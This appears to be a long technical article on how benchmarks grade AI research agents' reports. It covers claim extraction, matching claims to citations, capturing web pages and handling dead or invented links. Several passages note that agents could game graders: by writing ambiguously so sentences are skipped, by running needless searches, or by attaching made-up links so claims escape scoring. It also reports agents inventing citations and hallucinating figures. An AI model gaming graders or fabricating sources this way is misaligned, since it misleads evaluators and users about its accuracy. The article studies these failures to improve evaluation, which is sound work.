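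The model puts any context it adds in square brackets. The first e-bike claim might read, "At −10 °C, the Corvo 500 [e-bike] lost about 30% of its range [in the Halden Institute's November 2025 test]." This helps an auditor, because the extractor had to infer the bracketed words, so they are more likely to be wrong.

Anyone who copies the published prompt should proofread its examples. One changes a claim that other agencies *decreased* their deficit into a claim that they *increased* it. Another lists Jane Doe's view of networking twice and leaves out John Smith's. A strong model may ignore these mistakes, but they demonstrate the kind of error the prompt is supposed to prevent.

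### What the refusals cost

Claimify doesn't guess at the meaning of an ambiguous sentence, which protects an agent from blame for something it didn't say. But it discards the whole sentence, including the parts that are clear. One answer in the study cited CNN for the view that solar power is among the best solutions to the climate crisis because it emits no greenhouse gas or air pollution, and added that solar could dominate the US grid in as little as ten years. Claimify couldn't determine whether the ten-year forecast was also CNN's, or when the ten years began, so it extracted nothing, although a verifier could have checked the statement about emissions.

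If a grader skips ambiguous sentences, an agent loses no points for false statements that are ambiguous. An agent trained against such a grader might learn to write ambiguously, though nobody seems to have tested this. A simple precaution would be to report the number of skipped sentences next to the score, so that readers can spot an unusually evasive report. Another would be to extract the unambiguous parts of a sentence and skip only the rest.

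Refusals were rare in the original experiments. Metropolitansky and Larson took 6,490 sentences from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers and removed 9% of them before measuring each method's coverage. Most of those removed were fragments, list introductions and references. Only about 1% of all the sentences were removed solely because Claimify had refused them. Removing these slightly inflates Claimify's result, since a refused sentence can't count as a missed one. If all of these sentences contained claims, counting them as misses would lower the share of claim-bearing sentences that Claimify caught from 93.9% to roughly 92%.

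### Three tests of an extractor

An extractor can fail by adding something that isn't in the report, leaving something out, or removing context that a claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson designed a separate test for each failure and compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, a 2024 method that splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. All four ran on GPT-4o.

| Method | Claims entailed by the text | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements kept out | Context test passed (Google / Bing) |
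|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% / 80.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% / 79.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% / 78.7% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% / 78.6% |

The first test is for entailment, which means that a claim must be true if the text is true. For both Claimify and VeriScore, 99% of claims passed, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. DnD produced more than twice as many claims as Claimify, and about one in nine of DnD's claims were not entailed by the text.

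GPT-4o also judged these results. Metropolitansky and Larson checked 80 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with five. In three of those, GPT-4o had approved a claim that the text didn't entail. One claim mentioned "NASA's Curiosity rover", although the text never said the rover was NASA's. This is the same kind of error as the 500 Wh battery, and GPT-4o may have missed it because its training data also covered who built the rover. Three wrong approvals in 80 is a higher rate than the 1% of failures reported for Claimify, so "about 99%" is a more reasonable reading than "99.0%".

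For the second test, a model broke each sentence into pieces of information, called elements, and marked each one as verifiable or not. Another prompt checked which elements appeared in the extracted claims. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good extractor should return the numbers of stars and stripes and ignore "iconic". A simpler test that only checks whether the extractor found any claim in the sentence would give full marks to an extractor that returned just "The American flag is iconic".

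Claimify missed about an eighth of the verifiable elements, and VeriScore missed 44%. Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists to SAFE's because they contained so little unverifiable material, but a short, clean list can still leave out much of what a grader should check. Nor is 99% entailment enough on its own, because an extractor that returned one correct claim from each report would score 100%.

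DnD missed the least, so someone who worries mostly about undetected errors might prefer it. However, it also turned four-fifths of the unverifiable elements into claims. The verifier would then have to check whether the flag is iconic, and every such claim adds work and noise. Claimify was the only one of the four that did well both at capturing verifiable content and at leaving out unverifiable content.

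The third test treats missing context as a problem only if it changes the result of the check. People often disagree about whether a claim has enough context, so Metropolitansky and Larson had a model write a second version with as much context as possible. They searched the web separately for each version and compared the verdicts. For example, a report might say that John Smith defended government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search might find him opposing regulations on healthcare. Adding the podcast to the claim could reverse the verdict.

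The short version of a claim can get the same verdict as the long version but rely on evidence about something else. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence about Stephen Miller and US immigration policy, but a page about a building architect named John Miller would appear to support it. The test therefore also checks whether the evidence found for the short version supports the long one.

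Claimify passed for about 80% of its claims, only one to two points ahead of the others. In the Google version, adding context changed the verdict on 11.5% of Claimify's claims. For another 7.9%, the claim had support both with and without the added context, but the evidence for the shorter version didn't support the longer one. Some of these failures probably come from the searches, since two queries can return different pages even when the added context is irrelevant. A grader that checks claims against a cited page could avoid this problem by testing both versions against the same page.

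These experiments used one set of answers and a model from 2024. Current models would probably do better with any of the four prompts, and the differences between the prompts may be smaller. *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the three criteria to filter training data for a 14-billion-parameter extractor, which then detected factual errors better than versions trained with less filtering or none. *JointCQ* treats the question as part of the source text, because many answers are incomplete without it.

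### Tying each claim to its place in the report

The extraction prompt in *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) applies most of these lessons in a single call. The paper compared 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, each on 230 real financial requests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash extracted about 233,000 claims from the 4,140 responses, and an auditor model then checked them against the agents' traces and outside evidence. The average number of claims per response ranged from 28 for GPT-6 Luna to 127 for one DeepSeek configuration.

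The extractor is prompted to list every verifiable factual statement, even if the user's question didn't call for it, and to leave out forecasts, opinions and recommendations. Each claim may contain only one value, event, source attribution or causal statement. The extractor must not judge whether a claim is true or use outside knowledge.

The extractor keeps splitting a statement as long as evidence could independently support or reject one of its parts. This rule separates the e-bike's range from its charging time, but gives no reason to extract "the Corvo 500 exists" from the same sentence.

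Each claim must make sense on its own and keep every qualifier that matters. A numerical claim must name its subject, the quantity and the value, as well as the unit, currency, reporting period and date if the response gives them. Each claim therefore has a schema, even though the report as a whole does not. For example, one response about the toymaker Pop Mart said that "the stock" was up 16.6% "YTD" (year to date). The extractor rewrote this as a claim that Pop Mart's stock was up 16.6% since the start of the year, as of 21 September 2026.

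The extractor didn't always follow the instructions this well. A response about property funds explained what happens to returns "when" debt costs 5.5–6.5% and core assets yield 5–5.5%. The extracted claim says that core assets yield 5–5.5% "in the high-rate environment described". A reader can't understand this claim without looking up which environment the response described. The claim also states as fact what may have been a hypothetical example. The auditor could neither confirm nor refute the range.

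Each claim also comes with a *character span*, the positions in the response where the shortest passage stating the claim begins and ends. For the e-bike passage, a shortened record might look like this:

```json
{
  "claim_text": "In the Halden Institute's November 2025 test, the Corvo 500 e-bike lost about 30% of its range at −10 °C.",
  "claim_type": "numeric_fact",
  "subject": {"name": "Corvo 500"},
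  "predicate_or_metric": "loss of range",
  "value": 30,
  "unit": "%",
  "answer_span": {"unit_id": "U001", "start": 95, "end": 136}
}
```

A program can extract characters 95 to 136, which read "At −10 °C, it lost about 30% of its range". It can then confirm that the passage exists and contains the number 30. This is a stronger check than searching the whole report for "30". The program can also flag claims that share a span and a value as possible duplicates.

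Spans are even more useful for finding omissions, which the string searches described for schemas can't detect. A program can mark every passage a span covers, then list the numbers, dates and names left unmarked. Some will be in headings or opinions, but others will belong to claims the extractor missed.

The check has to allow for context from outside the span. For the claim about charging time, the shortest passage is "needed six hours to charge", which contains neither the temperature nor the e-bike's name. A program that required every word of the claim to appear there would reject a good claim. Looking for the main value inside the span and the added context in the sentences around it makes more sense. Even then, a program can't verify that the extractor linked "it" to the right e-bike.

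Language models can also miscount characters, so it is safer to ask for a verbatim quotation, as with schemas, and use ordinary code to find its position. If the passage occurs more than once, the model can copy a few more words to show which occurrence it means.

*AgenticFinBench* has two safeguards against bad extraction. The auditor reads the full response and can record when a claim doesn't match it. Before the agent loses points for a refuted claim, another check confirms that the evidence contradicts what the response actually said. This protects agents from false fails, but no equivalent check catches a claim that passed because the extractor had corrected or softened it. The study's expert reviews tested the auditor and the scoring rubrics, so they don't measure how often the extractor was wrong.

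### Pairing claims with links

To judge attribution, a grader also has to know which link belongs to which claim. This can be hard because a report may put one link after a whole paragraph, or use numbered references to a list at the end.

A model can pair statements with their sources, as in the FACT method from DeepResearch Bench (Du and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for long research reports. A judge model reads the report and extracts statements with their cited links. It then merges pairs that attach the same fact to the same link, so that an agent can't raise its score by repeating itself. Later calls compare each remaining statement with the text of the linked page.

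A model can use the meaning of the text to find the right link for each claim, for example by matching the Halden link to the test results rather than to the date the Corvo 500 went on sale. But it can also change the wording, skip a citation or attach the wrong link, and these mistakes can look like bad sourcing by the agent.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a parser with fixed rules. Most agents write their reports in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and other formatting. The parser removes code blocks, turns the rest into a tree, and finds the citations, including inline links, footnotes, numbered references and ranges of references. It then splits the text into sentences and pairs each one with one or more links.

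The parser can't invent a battery capacity or omit a temperature, because it copies sentences without rewriting them. It also gives the same result every time and needs no model calls. But it doesn't resolve pronouns, so the verifier would receive "At −10 °C, it lost about 30% of its range and needed six hours to charge" along with the page. The verifier can tell what "it" refers to if the page is about one e-bike, but not if the page compares ten. The sentence also contains two facts, and the whole sentence fails if either is wrong.

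Under the most questionable rule, the parser assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. Onweller and colleagues chose this because language models often use one reference for several related claims. In the e-bike passage, the rule correctly assigns the Halden link to the sentence about the November test. But it also assigns the link to the sentence about the March launch, which the test report may not mention.

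If the page doesn't mention the launch, the verifier marks that sentence as unsupported, and the passage scores two out of three. Without the rule, only the last sentence would have a link, and the passage would score one out of one. Neither result is quite right, because the launch date has no source. With the rule, the parser reports it as a citation that doesn't support its claim, and without the rule, the score leaves it out.

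### What the parser study found

Onweller and colleagues used the parser to grade the citations in reports by 14 models. A citation passed the strictest test, called Fact Check, only if the cited page supported the facts in the sentence. Missing or uncertain support counted as a failure.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
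| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Across the 11 frontier models, the share of claims supported by their cited pages ranged from 39% to 77%, although at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. A user who only checked that a few links led to pages on the right topic would greatly overestimate how often those pages support the claims. These models are now at least a generation old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how today's best agents perform.

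The sample may also be smaller than the 130 research queries the study describes. The shares of queries that produced a cited report are all multiples of one thirtieth, such as 16.7%, 83.3% and 96.7%. Some of these shares are impossible with 130 queries, so each model probably answered about 30. Pixtral Large produced valid citations for 16.7% of its queries, so its result would then come from about five reports.

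The pairing rule could explain part of the gap between relevance and support. An uncited sentence usually has the same topic as the sentence after it, so a page cited for the second is often relevant to the first without supporting it. Onweller and colleagues didn't measure how many pairs came from this rule, but it's possible to work out how large the effect would have to be.

Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which a sentence inherited its link from a later one. Let $p_d$ be the share of directly cited sentences that their pages support, and $p_i$ the same share for inherited links. The reported score is then

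$$S = (1-a)\,p_d + a\,p_i.$$

The rule lowers the score only if $p_i$ is smaller than $p_d$. In the worst case, the pages support none of the inherited pairs. Then $p_i = 0$, and the score for directly cited sentences is $S/(1-a)$:

| Model | Reported score | Direct citations if 20% of pairs were inherited | Direct citations if 40% were inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 96.0% | impossible |
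| GPT-5.4 | 47.7% | 59.6% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.9% | 48.6% | 64.8% |

So the rule could account for nearly all of Opus 4.5's failures, but it is less likely to explain the low scores. For GPT-5.4's direct citations to reach 90%, about 47% of its pairs would have to be inherited, and all of those would have to be unsupported. But some inherited links are right, as in the sentence about the Halden test. If 20% of the pairs were inherited and the pages supported a third of those, excluding them would raise GPT-5.4's score only from 47.7% to about 51%. The agents' instructions about citation format may also have kept uncited sentences to a minimum.

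The same problem affects the study's other main finding, that more searching made citations less accurate. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the support rate fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload. But more searching may also lead to longer reports with longer uncited stretches, which would produce more inherited links.

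If there were no inherited links at the lowest limit, a 28% share of unsupported inherited pairs at the highest limit would explain Opus 4.6's entire decline. For GPT-5.4, the share would have to be 79%, which is hard to believe. Extra searching therefore probably hurt GPT-5.4's citations, but the evidence that it hurt Opus 4.6's is weaker.

The parser could resolve much of this by labeling each pair according to whether the link was inside the sentence or came from a later one. It already has this information, so adding the labels would take little extra work. It could then report a separate score for each group, and someone could read a sample of the pairs with links from later sentences to see how often the link was meant for the earlier sentence.

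For a new grader, it makes sense to divide the work between code and a model. Code can make a numbered list of the report's links and their positions. The model can then extract the claims, with the context they need, and choose link numbers from the list for each claim, or null if it has no source. The model can't make up a URL this way, and the null option means it doesn't have to attach the Halden link to the launch date. If the model chooses a link several sentences away from the claim, the code can flag the pair for a person to check.

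## Choosing the source and capturing the page

After the extractor produces a claim, the grader checks it against a source. The main options are an answer key, the page the answer cites, the agent's trace, and evidence from a new web search. The same claim can pass against one source and fail against another.

In one example from *AgenticFinBench*, a user asked about chapter 2 of Benjamin Graham's investing book *The Intelligent Investor*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash replied that leading shares had returned roughly 8% a year from 1915 to 1970, against inflation of about 3%. The agent had found the inflation figure in someone's reading notes, so the inflation claim passes a check against the trace. It fails a check against the book, where average inflation for those years is about 2.5% and the 3% is an assumption about the future.

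| Source | Question it answers | Result for the 3% claim |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Does the value match what the task's author expected? | fails, if the key comes from the book |
| Cited page | Can the user confirm the claim by opening the link? | passes, if the link leads to the notes |
| Trace | Did the agent find this during its research? | passes |
| New web evidence | Is the claim true, as far as good sources show? | fails |

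When the model accurately copies a wrong number from its source, the user still has a wrong number, but the agent's developer would want to know that the error came from the source.

An answer key is the easiest source to use, but someone has to know the right answer in advance. Many tasks only allow a partial key. In the IKEA task, the grader can check the total against the $200–$600 budget without opening a page, but it needs the product page to check a price. Gou and colleagues' toolkit has a separate function for each kind of check.

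The cited page is the right source for checking attribution. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares research reports in pairs, describes a Gemini report on removing alcohol from wine. The report gave operating temperatures for a machine called a spinning cone column but cited a study of GoLo, a different process that runs under different conditions. The temperatures might still be right, but a user who followed the link couldn't confirm them.

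A new web search comes closest to testing whether a claim is true, but it takes the most resources and the result depends on what the search finds. Wu and colleagues therefore check only claims that could change the judge model's assessment. Their verifier tries the cited links before it searches for other sources, and a bad citation still fails even if another source supports the claim. For example, if a search confirmed the temperatures for the spinning cone column, the claim would count as true but the GoLo citation would still fail.

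### The two-stage audit in AgenticFinBench

The auditor in *AgenticFinBench*, DeepSeek V4 Flash, handles one question at a time. It receives the question, the response, the extracted claims and the agent's trace.

The auditor starts with the grounding check, which looks in the trace for support for every substantive part of the claim, including qualifiers such as dates. Tool outputs and retrieved text count as support, as do calculations whose inputs appear in the trace. The agent's own reasoning and plans don't count, because otherwise an agent could support a claim by repeating it in its reasoning.

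In the external check, the auditor decides whether the claim is true. It can reuse reliable material from the trace, and it searches for more if that material is insufficient or conflicting. It must open a source before relying on it, since a search-result snippet may leave out an important condition. The auditor can refute a claim only if the evidence explicitly contradicts the claim and covers the same period. If it finds no evidence for or against the claim, the claim is unverified.

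The two checks lead to four outcomes:

| Outcome | Support in the trace | External check | Approximate share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | yes | any result | 75% |
| Verified but ungrounded | no | true | 19% |
| Unverified | no | undecided | 5% |
| Hallucinated | no | false | 0.5% |

The shares combine the published results for all 18 configurations of a model and its *harness*, the software that runs it.

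The agent Kimi K3's claim that Pop Mart's stock had risen 16.6% since the start of the year is an example of a hallucination. The agent had retrieved a report that the stock was down 18% for the year at HK$153.70, which implies a starting price of about HK$187. It had also retrieved the latest closing price, HK$155.10, which is about 17% below that starting price.

A claim can be verified but ungrounded. For example, GPT-6 Astra correctly explained that the cost of capital includes both the interest lenders charge and the return shareholders demand, but none of its tools had returned a definition.

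A grader that used only the trace might flag every ungrounded claim as a hallucination. Depending on the configuration, between 42.72% and 91.45% of those flags would have been false alarms, because the external check found the claims to be true. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate. Most of its other ungrounded claims were unverified, and the auditor refuted only about one in 500.

Trace-only grading would be especially harsh on easy questions. On the two easier levels of the benchmark, an average of 36% of claims were true but ungrounded, compared with 13% to 16% on the two harder levels. Agents probably answer many easy questions from memory. An agent trained against a trace-only grader could learn to run unnecessary searches for facts it could give from memory.

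A grounding score also depends heavily on the harness, not just the model. For Claude Opus 5.5, the share of claims that were true but ungrounded ranged from 12% on a harness called Pi to 47% on one called DSH. In a comparison of three models on three harnesses, differences between harnesses accounted for 28.6% of the variation in this share, and differences between models for 8.8%.

Incomplete records can lower the score too. When the auditor can't read part of a trace or finish searching it, the claim being checked counts as ungrounded. The benchmark had only partial traces for two commercial agents, DuMate and Seed-2.1-pro on Trae Work, and 12% and 1% of their claims, respectively, were marked as grounded. Those figures may mostly reflect missing logs. It would be better to report "trace incomplete" as a separate result.

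The trace can also support a false claim, as it did with Graham's inflation figure. Across the 18 configurations, the auditor refuted 231 grounded claims and roughly 1,270 hallucinated ones, so about 15% of the claims it found to be false had support in the agent's own research. The benchmark's hallucination rate excludes these grounded claims, but they can still lower an agent's quality score.

### Withdrawn refutations and the effect on scores

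To guard against bad extraction, *AgenticFinBench* compares the evidence that refuted a claim with the full response before deducting points. Suppose the auditor refutes the e-bike claim that lost its temperature during extraction, because a summer test found no 30% drop in range. The response described range at −10 °C, so the summer test doesn't contradict it.

The benchmark then withdraws the refutation. If the claim was also ungrounded, its outcome changes from hallucinated to unverified, because removing bad evidence against a claim doesn't prove it true.

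Each confirmed error lowers the score by 3, 12 or 25 points out of 100, depending on how much it damages the response. An error in the most serious group also caps the score at 60. Claims that stem from the same error count as one error. In one response, DuMate attributed the management fee of BITQ, an exchange-traded fund, to active stock selection, although the fund passively tracks an index. This error lowered the score by 12 points, from 92.5 to 80.5.

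The audit changed the ranking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi led with about 95.4 points when only the task-specific rubrics counted, but it lost 7.58 points in the audit and fell to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI lost only 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first, with 89.2 points. The new order at the top is uncertain because the confidence intervals of the first and fourth configurations overlap, but the difference in how many points they lost is harder to dismiss.

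DeepSeek averaged 127 claims per response, and 41.7% of its responses contained at least one hallucinated claim. For someone who relies on a whole report, that percentage is more useful than the share of all claims that were hallucinated, which was only 0.62% and may make DeepSeek's deduction seem large.

Some evidence suggests that these deductions match expert judgement. Financial experts compared pairs of responses that the audited and unaudited scores ranked in opposite orders, without seeing either score. They agreed with the audited score in 66.1% of the pairs and with the unaudited score in 19.9%. In a separate test, the auditor's external verdicts matched the experts' on 92% of ungrounded claims. However, refutations make up only about 2% of ungrounded claims, so the auditor could get many of them wrong and still score 92%.

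### Cited and uncited statements

Reports usually mix linked and unlinked statements. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng et al., 2025), a benchmark based on academic survey papers, checks the two groups against different sources.

To test attribution, GPT-4o pairs each statement that has a link with its source, and the grader downloads the page. GPT-4o then finds the most relevant passage on the page and compares it with the statement.

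For statements without links, the grader removes common knowledge and asks Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the rest on the web. Each model judges every statement three times, and the majority of the six votes decides. The size of the majority is the confidence score. Six votes can end in a tie, so an odd number would be safer. The six votes are also less reliable than six independent ones, because repeated votes from one model are likely to share its mistakes.

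| System tested in July 2025 | Cited statements that match their source | Uncited statements judged true |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.9% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.7% | 92.6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 72.9% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.9% | 98.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 31.4% | 82.2% |

Cited and uncited statements are checked by different standards, so a higher pass rate for uncited statements doesn't show that agents are more accurate when they don't cite anything. An uncited statement passes if it is true, wherever the judge models find the evidence, but a true cited statement can fail because the linked page doesn't support it. Running the cited statements through the web check as well would make the two groups comparable.

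The two models with the best results for uncited statements were also the judges. They may have favoured their own answers, although under the same judges Gemini Deep Research did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.

A web search can't replace the cited page. For example, OpenAI Deep Research credited "Kulkarni et al. (2025)" with a training method and linked to a paper that describes it. Kulkarni isn't an author of that paper but did publish another one on the same subject. A quick search could turn up the other paper and make the attribution look right, but the author list on the linked paper shows that the name is wrong.

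A grader can also check only the cited pages and let uncited claims lower the score. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how research agents revise their reports, divides the number of supported claims by the number of cited claims for one score and by the number of all claims for another. On one set of questions, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research scored 63.6% on the first and 28.8% on the second.

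The gap suggests that more than half of its claims had no link. The 28.8% is therefore a fair measure of how much of the report a user could confirm from its links, but a poor measure of how much of it is true. In *ReportBench*, the judges accepted about 96% of the uncited statements from OpenAI's agent.

### Saving the page

A page can change between the time the agent reads it and the time the grader checks it. *Mind2Web 2* therefore works from saved copies. Its capture process has five steps:

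1. Collect the URLs from the answer.
2. Load each page in a browser.
3. Save the text and a screenshot near the time of the answer.
4. Process PDFs separately from ordinary web pages.
5. Have people capture the pages that block the automated browser.

If ordinary code also collects the URLs, an auditor who later finds a link the extractor missed will still have a copy of the page. The grader needs a browser because many shops load prices with a script after the page opens, so a simple download may not include the price.

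The verifier in *Mind2Web 2* receives both the page's text and a screenshot of it. Text is better for finding one price on a long page. The screenshot helps when the evidence is visual, such as when only the photo shows that a desk is black.

PDFs need their own step because text extraction can scramble tables and formulas. A number may end up next to the wrong row label and still look plausible. Wu and colleagues tell their verifier not to rely on unverified PDF tables or formulas alone for exact calculations. Keeping an image of each PDF page would let the verifier or a person check the layout.

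The human step matters because some servers refuse requests for a page, returning error 403. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from three models' answers to expert questions. Between 6.6% and 17.0% of the links returned this error, and most of those led to academic publishers.

Rao and colleagues then opened 383 of the refused links in an automated browser. Only 0.3% were dead, but the content loaded for just 16%. The rest showed a paywall or a bot check. A better browser therefore solves only a small part of the problem. A person can get past many bot checks, though some paywalled pages will need a subscription.

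### How a saved page can mislead

If a price changes after the agent visits a page, a grader that checks the page later can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Suppose an agent correctly reports a desk at $59.99 on Monday, and the shop raises the price to $69.99 on Wednesday. A grader that opens the page on Friday would reject that answer, and would accept one from an agent that had wrongly reported $69.99 on Monday.

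Saving the page soon after the answer makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because an agent may read a page an hour before it finishes. Prices can also depend on the visitor's country. The grader should save the time and location of each capture so that an auditor can tell when a mismatch might come from these differences rather than from the agent's error. Similarly, the auditor in *AgenticFinBench* interprets words like "latest" as of the time the agent wrote the response.

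Dates on the page can matter as well. In one *CompareDR* task, agents could only use research from before May 2024. A report cited a study with the year 2024 but no month, and the judge model gave the report 4 out of 5 for keeping to the time limit. The source's metadata showed that the journal had published the study on 27 September, so the score fell to 3. A capture that kept only the main text could have missed that date.

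The capture can also miss information in collapsed sections, such as a desk's measurements behind a shop's "Product details" button. The screenshot won't show the measurements, and the saved text may not include them if the page loads them only after a click. Collapsed content caused four grading errors in *Mind2Web 2*. The capture program could click on sections that look expandable before saving the page, but it would need to avoid buttons that change the product or add it to a basket.

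The URL variations that make links hard to match can also make a saved page seem missing. For example, the grader might save the page under an address with a tracking code and later look for the address without it. Removing everything after the question mark would fix that but could cause a worse error, since `?colour=white` and `?colour=black` may lead to different desks. It is safer to try the exact address first, then remove only known tracking parameters.

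The grader should also save the final address after any redirects. When a shop discontinues a desk, the old link may redirect to the home page without an error message. The capture then looks successful, although the saved page is unrelated to the claim.

Long pages may not fit into the verifier's input. If the software cuts off the end of a page, the verifier can't tell whether a missing fact appears after the cut or nowhere on the page. The same problem affects long answers. When Wu and colleagues ran another benchmark's grader for comparison, its 150,000-character limit truncated all four versions of one report. A grader should record every cut and search the whole text for relevant passages before marking a claim as unsupported.

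Some systems use a small model to summarise each page. For example, Chen and colleagues tested LangChain's Open Deep Research with GPT-4.1-nano as the summariser and the larger GPT-4.1-mini for the other steps. If a trace holds only such summaries, a grounding check compares the claim with the small model's summary and can miss errors introduced there. A similar error occurred somewhere between Graham's book and the reading notes on it, where an assumption about future inflation became a historical average, and everything that relied on the notes repeated the mistake.

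A grader that summarises pages itself runs the same risk. Copying passages word for word, as *ReportBench* does, is safer because it can't introduce a new error. The excerpt can still leave out a condition stated elsewhere on the page, so the verifier should have access to the surrounding text.

### When the page won't open

If a page can't be reached, the grader has a claim but no evidence to check it against. *Mind2Web 2* counts the claim as unsupported. *ReportBench* has a similar rule and treats a made-up link as a mismatch between statement and source. Wu and colleagues distinguish a failed retrieval from a contradiction, and their verifier can report that it has too little material to decide.

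Rao and colleagues tested links from ten models and agents, all from 2025 or earlier, and found that 5% to 18% of the links didn't work, not counting 403 errors. They then looked up the broken links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified a link as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

By this test, 3% to 13% of all links were invented. Rao and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because a real page would count as invented if it disappeared before the archive saved it.

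The choice of rule can change how two agents compare. Let $d$ be the share of an agent's links that are dead, $h$ the share that are invented (and therefore also dead), and $s$ the share of working links that support their claims. If every claim has one link, three possible scores are

$$A = (1-d)\,s, \qquad B = \frac{(1-d)\,s}{1-(d-h)}, \qquad C = s.$$

Rule A counts every dead link as a failure. Rule B counts invented links as failures but leaves out stale ones. Rule C leaves out both. The table uses the measured rates of dead and invented links and assumes that 80% of working links support their claims:

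| System | Dead links | Invented links | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with search | 5.4% | 5.4% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 80% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 71.9% | 77.0% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 65.2% | 68.8% | 80% |

GPT-4.1 beats OpenAI Deep Research under rule A but loses to it under rule B, because all of GPT-4.1's dead links appear to be invented. All three systems tie under rule C, even though the Gemini agent invented about one link in eight.

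Rule C also creates a bad incentive, because an agent with no source for a claim can attach a made-up address to have the claim left out of the score. The QUEST reward leaves out citations labelled "unknown", so it could create the same incentive if dead links receive that label.

Blocked pages can distort the comparison even more. In the test with expert questions, 17.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were blocked and 9.4% were dead, compared with 6.6% and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If both agents had an 80% support rate on the pages that could be read, counting blocked and dead links as failures would give Claude 58.9% and Gemini 71.4%. If people captured all the blocked pages and only dead links counted as failures, the scores would be 72.5% and 76.6%. The gap would shrink from 12.5 points to 4.1 without any change in either agent's answers.

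One website can distort the measured share of dead links. About 18% of GPT-5.1's links led to Reddit, which limits automated requests. Rao and colleagues opened some of these links by hand, treated them all as working, and found that 8.5% of the model's links were dead. If they had counted every Reddit link as dead, the figure would have been 26.7%.

A claim should fail attribution if its link was invented or was already dead when the agent answered. If the grader first tries the link months later, the page may have disappeared since then, and the agent shouldn't lose points for that. *Mind2Web 2*'s strict rule is therefore reasonable as long as the grader captures pages promptly and a person checks any that are blocked. Otherwise, it would penalise agents for the grader's failures.

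None of these cases shows that the claim is false, so the grader should leave correctness undecided until it has other evidence. Telling the judge model not to treat a failed retrieval as a contradiction may not be enough. Wu and colleagues gave their judge that instruction but still found cases where it lowered a score because it couldn't open a source. Ordinary code can enforce the rule more reliably. If the capture fails, the code can record whether the page was blocked, stale or apparently invented, and skip the call to the verifier.

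## Checking a claim against its source

A verifier can't judge a value such as "44b5506" on its own, because the string is neither true nor false. The grading script therefore puts each extracted value into a sentence for the verifier to check.

### Turning a value into a claim

The LLaVA script in *Mind2Web 2* has a fixed sentence for each kind of check. Slightly shortened, they are:

| Check | Sentence with the value filled in | Compared with |
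|---|---|---|
| Commit ID | This ID "44b5506" matches this ID "44b5506" | answer key |
| Source of the ID | This page shows or mentioned the commit ID "44b5506" | linked pages |
| Date | The provided date "December 7, 2023" matches the expected date "Dec 7, 2023" | answer key, with the linked pages as evidence |
| Contributor | The name "Arthur Zucker" matches one of the names in this list | answer key |
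| Profile | This is a GitHub profile page for "Arthur" | profile page |

A page can satisfy "shows or mentioned" without showing that commit 44b5506 added LLaVA. A forum thread in which someone complains about the commit would pass, and so would a list of hundreds of commits that includes it. The loose wording does little harm here because another check compares the ID with the answer key. Many tasks have no key, so for those the page check has to cover the whole requirement.

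A good claim names the item, the property, the value and any condition the user set. Suppose an answer gives $59.99 as the price of a desk, but the linked page sells that desk for $69.99 and advertises a smaller one for $59.99. The claims "The page mentions $59.99" and "The page shows a desk for $59.99" both pass, even though the answer is wrong. The claim "$59.99 is the price of the desk named in the answer" correctly fails.

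The contributor check can count the same person twice. The script checks up to five names separately, and each one only has to match any name on the expected list. If an answer lists "Arthur" and "Arthur Zucker" as two people, both pass, so the answer can omit Lysandre Debut and still get five matches. Removing each expected name from the list after it is matched would fix this.

The profile check is less strict than the request. The user wanted the full name shown on each profile, but the sentence only identifies whose profile it is. The script compares the name with the key, which accepts "Arthur" for Arthur Zucker, and never checks the name against the profile page.

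### The two verifier prompts

Gou and colleagues use one verifier prompt for claims that need no page and another for claims that do. Under the first, simple prompt, the judge model may use logic, basic factual knowledge and simple reasoning to label a claim "Correct" or "Incorrect". The prompt's examples are a sum and a comparison of two names.

With the page prompt, the model receives the text and screenshots of one page and decides whether they fully support the claim. It must find an exact match or explicit support, and it should check the screenshots if the text doesn't seem to contain the information. It may apply common sense, but the verdict must rest mainly on evidence from the page. Both prompts also require an explanation.

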